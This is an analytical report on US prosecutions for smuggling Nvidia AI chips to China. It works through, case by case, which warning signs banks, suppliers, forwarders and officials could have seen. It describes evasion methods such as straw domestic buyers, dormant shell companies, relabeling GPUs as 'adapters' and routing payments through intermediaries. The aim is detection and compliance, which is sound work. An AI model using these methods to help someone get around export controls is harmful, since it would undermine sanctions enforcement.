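The payer should be compared with the declared end user. The recipients' failure to pay was not itself a warning sign, because they were freight companies, which aren't supposed to pay for the goods they carry. If the $1 million had come from a Singapore cloud company that had hired one of these forwarders, the payer and the consignee would still have been different, but the payment would not have been strange.

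Even there, a mismatch can be innocent. A parent company may pay for a subsidiary's equipment, a large group may make all its payments from one office in Hong Kong, and a leasing company may buy servers for someone else to operate. Checking only whether the names match would produce many false alarms.

For AI chips, though, one innocent explanation, that a Chinese parent was paying for its Malaysian subsidiary, would have meant that the sale needed a license. Since November 2023 the license requirement had also covered Chinese-owned companies abroad, and US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. If ALX had explained the $1 million this way, the next step would have been to ask for the license. A payment from China was therefore a stronger warning in January 2024 than it would have been a few months earlier.

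### Who could see that ALX's money came from China

ALX's bank was the first outsider to have this information. It could have seen a series of transfers from Hong Kong and China into a small computer company's account, and the company's payments to Super Micro. But it had no delivery address to show that the goods paid for from China were going to Malaysia.

Without that, the payments were only mildly suspicious. American companies lawfully sell a lot of computer equipment to Chinese customers, and most of it doesn't involve advanced AI chips. The bank had a reason to look more closely after FinCEN and BIS named GPUs in their November 2023 notice, and it could have asked for the invoice behind the $1 million. An invoice to the Chinese payer for H100s would have raised the question of an export license, while an invoice to a customer in Singapore would have shown that somebody else was paying.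 But ALX could have forged an invoice for a different product, and a bank employee who knows little about servers might have accepted it.

Super Micro, by contrast, knew the product, the quantity and the declared customers, but its payment presumably came from ALX's American account, which would not have shown whether the money started out in Tokyo or Shenzhen. To find out more, it would have had to ask ALX for proof that the end user had paid. That request is intrusive in ordinary commerce, but it seems more reasonable when a new company places its first large order for chips that require a license for export to China.

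The export filing has no entry for who paid. The government could have seen repeated shipments to freight companies, but it would have needed the bank's information to see that none of those companies was a paying customer.

Nobody outside ALX is known to have had both the payment records and the mismatched export filings before the goods left. The US government was best placed to compare them, since BIS agents can use banks' suspicious activity reports alongside export filings. But American banks do not routinely report ordinary foreign wire transfers to the government. If ALX's bank never found the payments suspicious enough to report, BIS had no bank report to compare with the export filings.

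### Earthmade's order for 27 servers

One Earthmade transaction that prosecutors describe shows how ordinary such a deal could look. According to *San Gabriel Man Charged in $300M China Smuggling Case* (2026), Lui ordered 27 servers worth about $7.6 million from an American manufacturer in January 2024. He and an alleged co-conspirator then arranged to ship them from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur.

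The price works out to about $281,000 per server, close to the estimate for Aperia's. The order was also small enough for an ordinary data center. The 27 servers would need about 270 kilowatts before cooling, which a buyer in Kuala Lumpur could rent without building anything. The power and order-size checks that might have caught Aperia would probably have missed this order.

It also made sense for Earthmade, a computer dealer, to order servers, unlike the supposed real estate company in the Tampa case, which the U.S. Department of Justice says never took part in a property deal. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, found that Earthmade's website offered a wide range of servers based on Super Micro's hardware, one Dell server and several Nvidia products. Kovar saw the website after the alleged conduct, so it may have looked different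 in January 2024. When Kovar's publication phoned Earthmade in October 2026, it reached a recording asking callers to leave a message for "Greg". That's a little surprising for a company that allegedly shipped $300 million of servers, but Lui had just been arrested, and many honest small dealers have a similar voicemail.

The manufacturer, which prosecutors have not named, would have relied on what Earthmade told it about the customer. Lui and the co-conspirators allegedly used false documents to tell American manufacturers that the equipment was going to permitted end users in places where it needed no license. A manufacturer that only filed these documents would have had complete paperwork for what looked like a lawful sale. Calling the named end user might have exposed the lie, but it isn't publicly known whether the end users were real or were cooperating with Earthmade.

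The packing list would not have helped a forwarder tell this shipment from a lawful one. Prosecutors say it indicated that the servers contained controlled GPUs, which could not go to China without a license. But the stated destination was Malaysia, and the packing list for a genuine shipment of the same servers there would have shown the same thing. The list may still help prosecutors show that the people handling the order knew what was in the boxes. Earthmade allegedly described the goods correctly but lied about where they would end up, the reverse of ALX's alleged method in December 2024.

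At the same price per server, the scheme's $300 million would buy over a thousand servers, which would need more than 10 megawatts of power. The 27 in this order would be about 2.5% of that total. A manufacturer that supplied a large share of the servers could have noticed a small Californian dealer suddenly becoming a major exporter to Southeast Asia. But prosecutors refer to manufacturers in the plural, so Earthmade may have split its purchases, as Aperia allegedly did.

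### The email to a Malaysian official

In March 2024, two months after the purchase order, an alleged co-conspirator told a Malaysian government official by email that the 27 servers had gone on to a buyer in China. The published accounts do not explain why the person sent the email, which could have been a reply to a routine question about where the servers were.

The email came too late to stop those 27 servers, but it could still have helped stop later ones, because Earthmade allegedly kept receiving money from Malaysia until October. If the $176 million that prosecutors describe arrived evenly over the ten months, about $120 million of it came in after March. A single message from Malaysia to BIS at that point could have led to questions about Earthmade's next shipment.

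It is less clear that the official had any reason to send one. Breaking the US license rule was not necessarily an offense in Malaysia, much as in Singapore, and someone in a Malaysian office might have read the email as an ordinary statement that the goods had left the country. Malaysia began requiring permits to ship US-origin AI chips only in 2025, under American pressure, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Had that rule been in force, the email would have prompted an obvious follow-up about the permit.

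The permit requirement has a weakness too, because smugglers can ship without applying. The servers in the $12.2 million shipment that Malaysia intercepted had arrived from another Asian country, falsely declared as electric components. As with ALX's label, officials could apply the rule on AI servers only after they found out that the boxes contained them.

### When a shipping company pays for the servers

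Earthmade's payments looked different from ALX's. According to the indictment, Earthmade received more than $176 million from two companies in Malaysia between January and October 2024. Kovar calls them shipping companies, while *San Gabriel Man Charged in $300M China Smuggling Case* describes them more loosely as companies involved in shipments.

This money looked less suspicious than ALX's because it came from the country where servers were going. Malaysia was building data centers quickly in 2024, and an American dealer could easily have had large, lawful customers there. If the two companies also received the servers, the payer and the consignee would have matched, and a bank or exporter that checked only for a mismatch would have flagged ALX and passed Earthmade.

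How suspicious the payments look depends on what business the two companies were in. If they were freight forwarders, they had no use for $176 million of AI servers and were most likely paying with somebody else's money. A forwarder may pay customs duty or storage fees and bill the client for them, and some logistics groups finance their customers' purchases, but even a large forwarder would rarely have a reason to pay one computer dealer an average of almost $18 million a month. If "involved in shipments" means that the companies were distributors that imported and sold hardware, the payments would be much more normal, and the next question would be who their customers were.

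Earthmade's bank was well placed to find this out. It had the payers' names without needing an invoice or air waybill, and there were only two to look up. It would also have seen the total grow month by month. Its customer file should have included a rough estimate of Earthmade's expected business, which the bank could have compared with the payments. The November 2023 notice had already told banks to look out for payments from companies at likely transshipment points, two months before the first of this money arrived.

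The manufacturers would have seen much less. They received orders and presumably payment from Earthmade, so the Malaysian companies might not have appeared in their accounts. A manufacturer that sold to Earthmade on credit had a good reason to ask how a small dealer would pay for a $7.6 million order, but one that was paid in advance would have taken no financial risk and might not have asked.

The export filing for the 27 servers should have listed a consignee in Malaysia, a value of about $7.6 million and the reason for shipping without a license. If the consignee was a shipping company, the government could have noticed that from the filing alone, but the filing would not have shown that a shipping company was also paying. If the consignee had an ordinary business name, the government could not have assumed that it was the real user.

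The $176 million in payments covers ten months and two payers, while the $300 million covers servers sent in 2023 and 2024. The rest of the money may have come in 2023 or from other companies. The figures may also not be directly comparable, since one is money received and the other is the value of the goods. The bank therefore had a strong warning sign in 2024, but there is no public evidence that it had one when the alleged shipments began.

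Earthmade's bank had an easier job than ALX's because it could have questioned the payments using only its own records and the payers' websites, while ALX's bank needed to know where the goods were going. A bank can also ask a customer for an explanation without first concluding that a crime occurred. Neither bank's response is publicly known, and one or both may have filed a report, which US law would require them to keep confidential.

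### Case record: ALX Solutions

| Signal | Kind | Who held it | Earliest date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments came from companies in Hong Kong and China | Payment | ALX's bank | By January 2024 | Complaint, unproven |
| None of the companies that received the goods paid for them | Payment and shipment | ALX; the US government, if the bank reported the payments | Not public | Complaint, unproven |
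| Freight companies received at least 21 shipments | Shipment | Forwarders; US government | Not public; most before December 2024 | Complaint, unproven |
| Declared customers were in Singapore and Japan, but shipments went to Singapore and Malaysia | Customer and shipment | Super Micro held the orders; US government held the filings | From August 2023 | Order papers, as reported in the press |
| Company founded shortly after the October 2022 controls | Customer | Company registry; Super Micro, if it checked | Before August 2023 | Complaint, unproven |
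| False label on a shipment of GPUs | Shipment | US customs, if it inspected the goods | December 2024 | Complaint, unproven |

### Case record: Earthmade Computer

| Signal | Kind | Who held it | Earliest date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Malaysian companies, reportedly shipping companies, paid $176 million | Payment | Earthmade's bank | From January 2024 | Indictment, unproven |
| False statements about end users and destinations | Customer | Manufacturers, if they contacted the end users | From 2023 | Indictment, unproven |
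| Orders large for a small dealer | Customer | Manufacturers, each for its own sales | Not public | Inferred from the alleged total |
| Email saying that 27 servers had gone to a buyer in China | Shipment | Malaysian official | March 2024; too late for those servers | Indictment, unproven |

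## Tampa: a real estate company that bought AI chips

In the Tampa case, a federal indictment unsealed on 19 November 2025 accuses four people of using a company called Janford Realtor, LLC to buy Nvidia GPUs and export them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Unlike ALX and Earthmade, which sold computers, Janford had the name of a real estate company, though prosecutors say it never took part in a property deal.

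Anyone who read the buyer's name on a purchase order could have seen that something was odd. But the supplier for at least some of the orders was the company of Brian Raymond, one of the four defendants.

### The four defendants

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li owned and controlled Janford. Ho, Li and Jing Chen allegedly found buyers in China who ordered through Janford, and Raymond supplied GPUs through an electronics company in Alabama.

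| Defendant | Alleged role | Counts | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hon Ning Ho | Co-owner of Janford | 18: five under the export law, three for smuggling, ten for money laundering | Charged; in custody |
| Brian Raymond | Owner of the Alabama supplier | 12: three under the export law, one for smuggling, eight for money laundering | Charged; free on bond |
| Cham Li | Co-owner of Janford | Four: two under the export law, one for smuggling, one for money laundering | Charged; in custody before a detention hearing |
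| Jing Chen | Found buyers in China | Four, the same as Li | Charged; in custody |

The custody details come from Hurtado, Eastland and Herszenhorn, in *US accuses four of smuggling advanced Nvidia chips to China*, and date from the week of the arrests. News coverage has not reported a plea, verdict or sentence for any of the four. A federal case can change considerably in a year, so some of this information may be out of date. As far as is publicly known, the charges are unproven.

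Leaving aside the conspiracy counts, Ho faces four counts of breaking the export law, which matches the number of exports. Raymond faces two, and the others face one each. So prosecutors may be tying Raymond to only two of the four exports, but their announcement doesn't say which.

### Two exports that arrived and two that agents stopped

The first two exports allegedly delivered 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. They went through Malaysia, according to StratNews Global's *U.S. Charges Four in Illegal Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. The A100 dates from 2020 and was much slower than Nvidia's newest chips by the time of these exports, but it can still train AI models. After the arrests, an Nvidia spokesperson said that even small sales of older products on the secondary market get strict scrutiny, which may suggest that these A100s were second-hand or leftover stock.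 If so, Nvidia's sales records might have led only to the chips' first owner.

The third export was to be ten supercomputers containing H100s, made by Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). Hurtado and colleagues attribute them to HP Inc., a separate company. The fourth was to be 50 H200s, sold separately from servers. Agents stopped both exports, which were due to go through Thailand. The dates of these two attempts are not public, so it is hard to say why the route changed. Malaysia introduced its permit rule for AI chips in 2025, which might have made Thailand more attractive, or the buyers may just have had a contact there.

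Nothing in the published accounts shows what alerted the agents. BIS, Homeland Security Investigations and the Defense Criminal Investigative Service investigated the case, and they could have started from an export filing, a cargo inspection, a bank's report or an informant. Agents may also have learned about the A100s after the chips had shipped, then watched for Janford's next order. In that case, records of the first shipments would have helped stop the later ones, but nothing public confirms this.

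Prosecutors are seeking forfeiture of the 50 H200s, but their announcement doesn't mention forfeiting the supercomputers. This may be because agents seized the H200s on their way out of the country, while the supercomputers never left the seller.

A few weeks after the arrests, President Trump announced that the United States would allow some H200 sales to China. FOX 13's *Weeks after Tampa indictments over AI chip smuggling, Trump authorizes exports* describes these as the same chips the defendants allegedly smuggled. That is true of the 50 H200s, but exporters still need a license to send them there, and prosecutors say none of the four defendants applied for one.

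### What the name gave away

Gregory Kehoe, the US attorney in Tampa, described a realty company sending GPUs to Southeast Asia as "a round peg in a square hole", according to FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*. BIS's 1996 example of a bakery ordering lasers shows the same mismatch. A seller can check for it by comparing the buyer's line of business with what the buyer wants to purchase, and normally knows both before quoting a price.

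The mismatch between the buyer's business and the product is a strong signal here because so few kinds of business need an A100. The chip runs in a server and can't drive an ordinary monitor, so a real estate agency has almost no use for it. A mismatch like this would mean little for most products, since an agency has good reasons to buy laptops, furniture or a van.

Some real estate companies are closely involved with AI servers. Digital Realty, one of the world's largest data center operators, is legally a real estate investment trust. Screening software that rejected every buyer with "realty" in its name would reject Digital Realty. A property developer might also invest in a GPU rental business. The seller therefore also has to ask where the machines will run. Digital Realty could answer with the address of a data center.

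Janford gave an address, which FOX 13 calls phony, in an office building at a busy Tampa intersection. An office there is normal for a real estate agency, so looking it up on a map would not have alarmed a seller. But if the ten HPE machines were ordinary eight-GPU servers, they would have needed about 100 kilowatts before cooling, far more than a normal office can supply. Janford might have said the servers were going to a customer in Malaysia or Thailand, but then the seller would have had to ask who the customer was and why it was buying through a realtor in Florida.

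Several free checks were available to anyone who knew the company's name:

- Florida's company registry is free to search online, unlike Singapore's. It lists a company's managers, its address, its filing date and any changes of name.
- Florida also has a free database of licensed real estate brokers. A company that brokers property for others needs a license, so a missing one would be a bad sign. Prosecutors have not said whether Janford had one.
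- County property records are free too, but less useful, because a broker's name usually doesn't appear on the deeds of the homes it helps to sell.

The first of these might not have looked bad. Ho was Janford's registered agent and Li was a manager, according to TechYes' *Nvidia china smuggling ai chips h200*, and a seller would hope to find a registry entry naming two real people. The purchase order was probably more informative than anything a seller could have looked up.

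In May, presumably May 2025, Ho tried to change the company's name to "Janford AI Solutions Realty". The A100s had left months earlier. Somebody seems to have realized that the original name was a problem. A supplier or a bank may have asked about it, or Ho may simply have wanted to look more like an AI company. The attempt could have been a warning sign for later orders, since a company's previous name is worth checking if it adds "AI" to its name while buying GPUs. But many honest companies have also added "AI" to their names during the AI boom, so this is much weaker evidence than the original name.

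The renaming also shows how easily smugglers can avoid this warning sign. Registering a new company in Florida costs $125, and the founders can choose its name. A more careful smuggler would have bought the chips through a company called something like Tampa Cloud Computing, and the purchase order would have looked normal. It is still worth checking whether a buyer's name fits the order, because the check takes little effort and some smugglers are careless, but a fitting name is only weak evidence that the buyer is legitimate.

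### A supplier accused of taking part

All of this assumes that the seller wants to know. Prosecutors say Raymond did know, and supplied Ho with GPUs for illegal export. If that's right, no customer questionnaire at Raymond's company could have stopped the sales, because the person who could refuse them was in on the plan. *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (Gerut, 2025) reports that Raymond was the company's chief executive and only owner, so there may have been nobody else there with the authority to object.

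Prosecutors' main task is probably to prove that Raymond knew the GPUs were going to China. The sales from Alabama to Florida needed no export license, so they could have been legal if Raymond believed that Janford would keep the GPUs in the United States or sell them to a lawful user. The name on the orders makes that belief harder to accept from someone who sold AI hardware for a living, but an odd customer name alone does not prove that Raymond knew where the GPUs were going.

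A supplier that checked Raymond's background in 2024 would have found a plausible career in the industry and few reasons for concern. Gerut reports that the indictment describes Raymond's company, without naming it, as a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia GPUs. As with Aperia, the link to Nvidia could have reassured suppliers. On LinkedIn, Raymond claimed to run Bitworks, a "certified cloud partner", and to have become chief technology officer of the AI cloud company Corvex in October 2025. Corvex said that it had no part in the alleged conduct, that Raymond had been a consultant moving into a staff job, and that it had withdrawn the offer.

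Ho and others allegedly also bought GPUs from an American vendor other than Raymond's company. Prosecutors haven't named that vendor, and none of the four defendants is from it. If it was honest, the free check had a real chance of working there, and somebody either didn't make it or accepted the answer. But orders went through a second unnamed American company as well as Janford, and if that company had an ordinary technology name, its orders would have passed the check.

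### Records that Raymond did not control

Raymond's suppliers could have noticed the mismatch only if the order papers named Janford. A dishonest reseller would have given another name, or bought the chips for stock and named no customer. The supplier would then have needed proof of delivery, as Super Micro did with ALX.

HPE was better placed to notice warning signs than whoever first sold the A100s. If it sold the ten supercomputers new, it had a recent order. Machines like these also usually come with installation and a support contract, both of which require an address. A buyer who wanted neither would have matched one of the 1996 red flags. There is no public account of what HPE knew, or of whether Raymond's company or the other vendor placed the order.

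The US government may have had the mismatch in a single record, since an honest export filing for the first shipment could have put "Janford Realtor, LLC" next to a classification for advanced GPUs. In the ALX case, the government would have needed bank records to find the most suspicious fact. Here, it could have found the mismatch by listing every company that exported advanced GPUs to Malaysia in the past month and reading the names. The list can't be very long, and a person would pick out a realtor more reliably than a keyword filter would.

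This could have failed in a few ways. The second American company might have been listed as the exporter, or Raymond's company might have been, since Gerut describes the chips as shipping from Alabama. Prosecutors also accuse the defendants of falsifying paperwork and misleading US authorities, mainly about the destination. If they also misdescribed the goods, as ALX allegedly did, a search for GPUs would have found nothing. The filings would settle this, but they are not public.

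A freight forwarder that collected the boxes from Janford would have known the shipper's name and, from the packing list, the contents. Forwarders handle thousands of shipments and don't usually ask why a customer is in a given business, but it would have taken little expertise to notice that a real estate company was shipping AI chips.

### The wires from China

The defendants allegedly received more than $3.89 million by wire from China to pay for the scheme. FOX 13 reports that they "made" this money, but it was their budget rather than their profit, since they presumably spent most of it on chips. TechYes reports that Janford paid Raymond's company nearly $2 million, about half of the total.

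Prosecutors gave no value for the goods, so the comparison is rough. If the $3.89 million covered only the 400 A100s, it comes to about $9,700 per chip, which is believable for an older model. The two exports that agents stopped would have cost more. At the $281,000 per server that Earthmade allegedly paid, the ten HPE machines would come to $2.8 million. At an eighth of that price each, the 50 H200s would add almost $1.8 million. The total, about $4.6 million without the A100s, is more than all the wires combined.

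So the wires probably didn't cover all four exports in full. The buyers may have paid only a deposit on the last two, or sent some of the money another way. The HPE machines may also have been smaller or cheaper than Earthmade's servers. Because of this gap, $3.89 million may not be the full size of the scheme.

A bank would have seen these wires differently from the ones ALX received. Chinese buyers have bought property in Florida for years, and a few million dollars buys only a handful of homes, so wires from China into a real estate company's account could look ordinary. The company's name may have reassured a banker, even though it should have worried a GPU seller.

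Like Earthmade's bank, Janford's could have spotted the problem from its own records of outgoing payments, because a real estate company was allegedly paying an electronics company in Alabama. Money for a house normally goes to a title company or an escrow agent, and some of it comes back to the broker as commission. Office computers might have explained a single payment to an electronics company, but they did not explain a total of nearly $2 million. The payment dates are not public, so it's unclear how much of this the bank could have seen before the first A100s left in late 2024.

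### Case record

| Signal | Kind | Who held it | Earliest date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real estate company ordered AI chips | Customer | Raymond's company; possibly a second vendor | By late 2024 | Indictment, unproven |
| A real estate company exported AI chips | Customer and shipment | US government and forwarder, if the papers named Janford and the goods correctly | By late 2024 | Inferred; filings not public |
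| Janford paid an electronics company nearly $2 million | Payment | Janford's bank | Not public | Indictment, as reported in the press |
| $3.89 million in wires came from China | Payment | The defendants' banks | Not public | Indictment, unproven |
| Office address was allegedly phony | Customer | Vendors, if they visited | Not public | Local press report |
| Janford tried to add "AI Solutions" to its name | Customer | Company registry, if Ho filed the change there | May 2025; too late for the A100s | Documents, as reported in the press |

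## Houston: an inactive company that ordered $160 million of chips

Hao Global LLC's name could have belonged to any small trading business, whereas Janford Realtor's looked odd on a purchase order for GPUs. The Texas company was almost ten years old when it started buying Nvidia chips in October 2024. Hao Global and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, have pleaded guilty, so the evidence about its purchases is firmer than in the earlier cases, which still rest on allegations.

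### Two guilty pleas and a postponed trial

Federal prosecutors in Houston call the investigation Operation Gatekeeper. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas reports in *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* that Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. The second offense appears to be filing false export information. Covering Katy News reports that the offenses carry up to ten and five years in prison, respectively, and that Hsu agreed to cooperate. The court set Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026, but there is no public report of a sentence. Courts often postpone sentencing while a defendant is cooperating.

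Prosecutors charged two other people separately. Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in Brooklyn, faces up to 10 years in prison for conspiring to smuggle goods. Benlin Yuan, who runs the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, faces up to 20 years for conspiring to violate the export laws. Both have pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China. Hsu's plea does not prove the charges against either of them. Their trial was due to start on 15 June 2026, but the judge postponed it without setting a new date.

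BIS agents connect the cases through a Hong Kong logistics company, which The Wire China identifies as Fortune Global. The company paid Hao Global for some GPUs and was allegedly the customer for others that Gong's workers relabeled in New Jersey. Agents took those relabeled goods from the warehouse on 13 May 2025. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), the BIS affidavit against Yuan, says the smugglers offered $1 million to get the goods back because they thought an undercover agent had stolen them. Yuan allegedly joined the conspiracy on 21 May and sent employees to inspect the goods before the payment. His alleged conduct therefore came too late to be a warning sign for that shipment, though it could have been one for a later shipment.

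### A ten-year-old company with an empty office

Hsu founded Hao Global in November 2014, but it did no business until October 2024, according to Covering Katy News. The company operated from a vacant office suite. By May 2025 it had bought or tried to buy $160.8 million of chips from one supplier in North Carolina and paid about $53 million. Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025) reports that the orders were for 3,872 H100s and 3,160 H200s.

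It is less clear how many chips reached China. Covering Katy News reports that about $50 million worth did and that law enforcement stopped another $160 million, but the two amounts together would be more than Hao Global ordered. Prosecutors say completed and attempted exports together totaled at least $160 million.

A seller could have found Hao Global's founding date in a public register and would have been reassured by it. The company was founded almost eight years before the October 2022 controls, so it would have passed BIS's later check for companies founded after them, which ALX would have failed. But a register doesn't necessarily show whether a company has any customers, so a smuggler can use an inactive company to start trading with what looks like a ten-year history.

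The supplier would have had to ask Hao Global itself about its business, for example by requesting recent accounts and the names of other suppliers. A US attorney later said that the company had "virtually no assets or resources" (KEDT, 2025). That description came from the investigation, but an ordinary credit check might have suggested the same. Someone would have had to visit the office to see that it was empty.

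Inactivity is not very suspicious by itself, since people revive old companies for many lawful reasons. The size of the orders made it much more suspicious. At eight GPUs per server, the 7,032 chips would fill 879 servers and need about 9 megawatts, not counting cooling, roughly as much as the servers Aperia allegedly resold. Aperia had a cloud business, but Hao Global went from no sales to an order worth $10.8 million in its first month.

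The company also ordered baseboards, which are circuit boards that each hold up to eight GPUs, rather than finished servers. A baseboard needs a chassis, processors, memory and cooling to be usable, so the supplier could have asked who would build the servers. Some buyers keep a few baseboards as spare parts, but 879 is probably too many for that purpose. According to Fox, people in the network later discussed describing detained hardware as maintenance stock.

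### What Hsu told Lenovo

The complaints do not name the supplier. The Wire China identifies it as Lenovo, which has headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina, and reports that nothing in the court documents indicates that Lenovo took part in the smuggling.

Its account, based on court documents, describes two orders in detail:

- In October 2024 Hao Global bought 60 H100 baseboards for $10.8 million. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance team that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen.
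- In January 2025 it placed a $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards and paid a deposit of $1.5 million. Hsu said the end user was an AI company in Thailand. The buyer was Fortune Global.

Lenovo's files would therefore have shown the quantities, the prices and both supposed end users. They should also have included Hsu's written acknowledgment that regulated products could not leave the country without any required license. The acknowledgment may have helped prosecutors show that Hsu knew the rules, but it was little use as a check because a smuggler could also sign it.

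Lenovo told The Wire China that this was "a standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer that had falsified its identity and paperwork. That description fits the first order better than the second. Once Hsu had named a company in Thailand, Lenovo had reason to expect an export. Exports to Thailand needed no license at the time, so the order could still have been lawful, but Lenovo could have contacted the Thai company and asked where it planned to install 2,400 GPUs. Whether Lenovo did so isn't publicly known.

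Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Wire China that the question for a company like Lenovo was whether it should have done better due diligence. That depends partly on whether the named end users were real companies that had never heard of Hao Global, in which case a phone call to them might have stopped the sale.

### Why a domestic sale is hard to flag

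Hao Global was a straw buyer, a company that buys in its own name for someone else. In the first order, both the buyer and the supposed end user were American, so Lenovo had no foreign address to check. The sale needed no export license, and nobody had to file an export declaration until the goods were about to leave the country, after the supplier had handed them over.

Checking domestic buyers as carefully as foreign ones would be expensive, because the United States has many lawful buyers of AI servers. But a seller that carefully checks only export orders would miss schemes that use domestic buyers, as this one did. Many people had suspected smuggling through Malaysia or Singapore, Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, told The Wire China, but this scheme ran through the United States, where law enforcement is much more active. He wondered how many similar schemes there were.

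An international logistics company picked up the first baseboards at Lenovo's distribution center, so Lenovo didn't have to deliver them to the American end user. The company drove them to New York and flew them to Singapore, and they then went on to Hong Kong. Many honest buyers send their own carrier, so the pickup was only weak evidence of a problem. But Lenovo could have tested Hsu's story by insisting on delivering a new customer's first order to the data center, because Hsu would then have needed a real data center to receive it.

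The carrier knew the goods were going to Singapore, which Lenovo may not have known. But the carrier had no obvious reason to know that Hsu had promised them to someone in the United States. The shipping papers listed the goods as "Computer Servers", which was accurate enough that it probably didn't seem strange.

The second order was to ship in three batches, which gave Lenovo another chance. On 24 February 2025, BIS agents stopped the first batch in Atlanta. Covering Katy News reports that it contained 32 chips, while The Wire China reports 32 baseboards, which would hold 256 chips. According to CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*, the batch's shipping information was wrong and misclassified the goods.

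Less than three weeks later, on 14 March, Hao Global arranged to collect more GPUs from the same distribution center. BIS could have warned Lenovo by then, although agents may have preferred to watch where the next shipment went. Even without a warning, Lenovo could have asked for a delivery receipt from Thailand before releasing more GPUs. Hsu could not have produced a genuine receipt for the batch agents had stopped.

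### Money that came in and went out within two days

Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025, and two days later Hsu paid that amount to Lenovo as the deposit. Hao Global's bank could have seen both payments more than a month before the Atlanta shipment.

Resellers often collect a deposit from a customer and pass it on to their supplier, but it looks odd that a company with no earlier business was doing this with a Hong Kong logistics firm's money. The bank could have asked what the payment was for without knowing anything about GPUs. If Hsu had answered with the Lenovo order, the bank could have asked why a Hong Kong company was paying for equipment supposedly going to Thailand.

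The Wire China found that someone had set up Fortune Global's website with an email address belonging to Shengda, a logistics company in Shenzhen. One of Fortune Global's suppliers had also described it in regulatory filings as a Shengda subsidiary. A bank could have looked for this kind of link, but Lenovo, like the manufacturers in the Los Angeles cases, may never have seen the original payer's name.

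Prosecutors say Hao Global received more than $50 million that originated in China. Much of it came through intermediaries, including some in Thailand, Singapore and Malaysia. A bank might have seen only the last company in the chain, and a payment from Thailand would have seemed consistent with the claimed Thai end user. The direct payment from Hong Kong was therefore a clearer warning than many of the others.

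The network seems to have worried more about bank records than about background checks. Fox describes a June 2025 document about how to explain the goods that BIS had detained in New Jersey. The document called one company in the paperwork a shell that would not survive close scrutiny, and suggested building it a simple website. It also warned that BIS might obtain a Singapore company's records of international bank transfers, but proposed no equally easy fix for that.

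### Adapters that filled three pallets

After the Atlanta stop, Hao Global sent GPUs to a warehouse in the New York area. *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), sworn by a BIS agent against Gong, says workers at warehouses there covered Nvidia's name and barcodes with labels for an apparently invented brand, "SANDKYAN". Not all the goods came from Hao Global, as papers found in the New Jersey warehouse named a Massachusetts GPU retailer as the seller of some of them.

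The new labels could have fooled a customs officer who glanced inside a box, but an officer could also have checked the export filings. Between 12 March and 13 May 2025, a New York shipping company declared exports to Canada as "adapter group", "adapter module" or "adapter board". In the filings, it stated that no license was required, left the export classification blank, and listed an air freight facility near Toronto's airport as the ultimate destination.

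A blank classification and a vague description are probably common among honest exporters of cheap parts. The freight facility was a stronger sign, because goods do not normally end their journey at an airport. The filings named a Colorado company as the exporter, but when agents visited its address, they found a co-working space where nobody had heard of it. Customs could not visit every exporter, but it could have picked out new ones sending repeated shipments to a freight facility.

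Comparing the description with the size of the shipment might also have raised suspicion. One set of papers from March listed 23 "adapters" on three pallets, with Fortune Global as the final recipient. That is about eight per pallet, unusually few for most things called adapters. Agents believe they were GPUs. If they were baseboards at the price in Hao Global's second order, about $185,000 each, they were worth more than $4 million.

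The value that the exporter declared for them is not public. The true value would have looked absurdly high for 23 adapters, so a smuggler would probably have declared a low one. A low value might have looked normal for adapters, but the weight would still have been hard to explain. A customs officer who compares only value and description could miss the mismatch between the weight and the number of pieces.

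The papers for a later shipment of 85 A100s, worth about $663,000, contradicted each other. Yuan's company had allegedly stored the chips in its Virginia office. Fox says the shipment's description was "Contactors Controller", while the packing list and invoice called the goods "PCIE Modules". A contactor is an electrically operated power switch, and a PCIe module is a computer part. The forwarder could have noticed the mismatch without opening a box. A packing slip seen a few days earlier had also listed the destination as Germany rather than Taiwan. BIS stopped this shipment, but it had already received a tip from an employee of Yuan's company.

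The logistics company that ran the New Jersey warehouse was even better placed to notice warning signs. The orders it received usually gave the number, weight and dimensions of the pallets, but not their contents. Its representative had watched visiting "engineers" open boxes marked Nvidia, and took photographs. An honest customer may want expensive hardware tested before it ships, but the missing descriptions were unusual enough to ask about. Agents learned about the pallets when they interviewed the representative on 10 May 2025, and they removed more than $30 million of equipment three days later.

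### The H200 decision in court

On 8 December 2025, the day prosecutors announced the case, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, one of the chips in the case, to approved customers in China. The US government would get 25% of the revenue, according to Axios' *DOJ* (2025). The defense tried to use Trump's announcement at trial.

Lawyers for one of the two remaining defendants argued that information about Trump's dealings with Nvidia and China might help prove their client innocent. In early June 2026, Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to look for relevant presidential statements, including unpublished ones. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026) reports that Hoyt treated the president and the Justice Department as parts of the same prosecuting branch of government, and had indicated that dismissing the case would be justified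 if prosecutors did not produce the material.

Prosecutors replied that the communications were privileged. On 15 June Hoyt withdrew the demand, deciding that prosecutors had met their disclosure duties without the White House records, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). The ruling removed the immediate threat of dismissal but did not decide whether the defense could raise the policy change before a jury.

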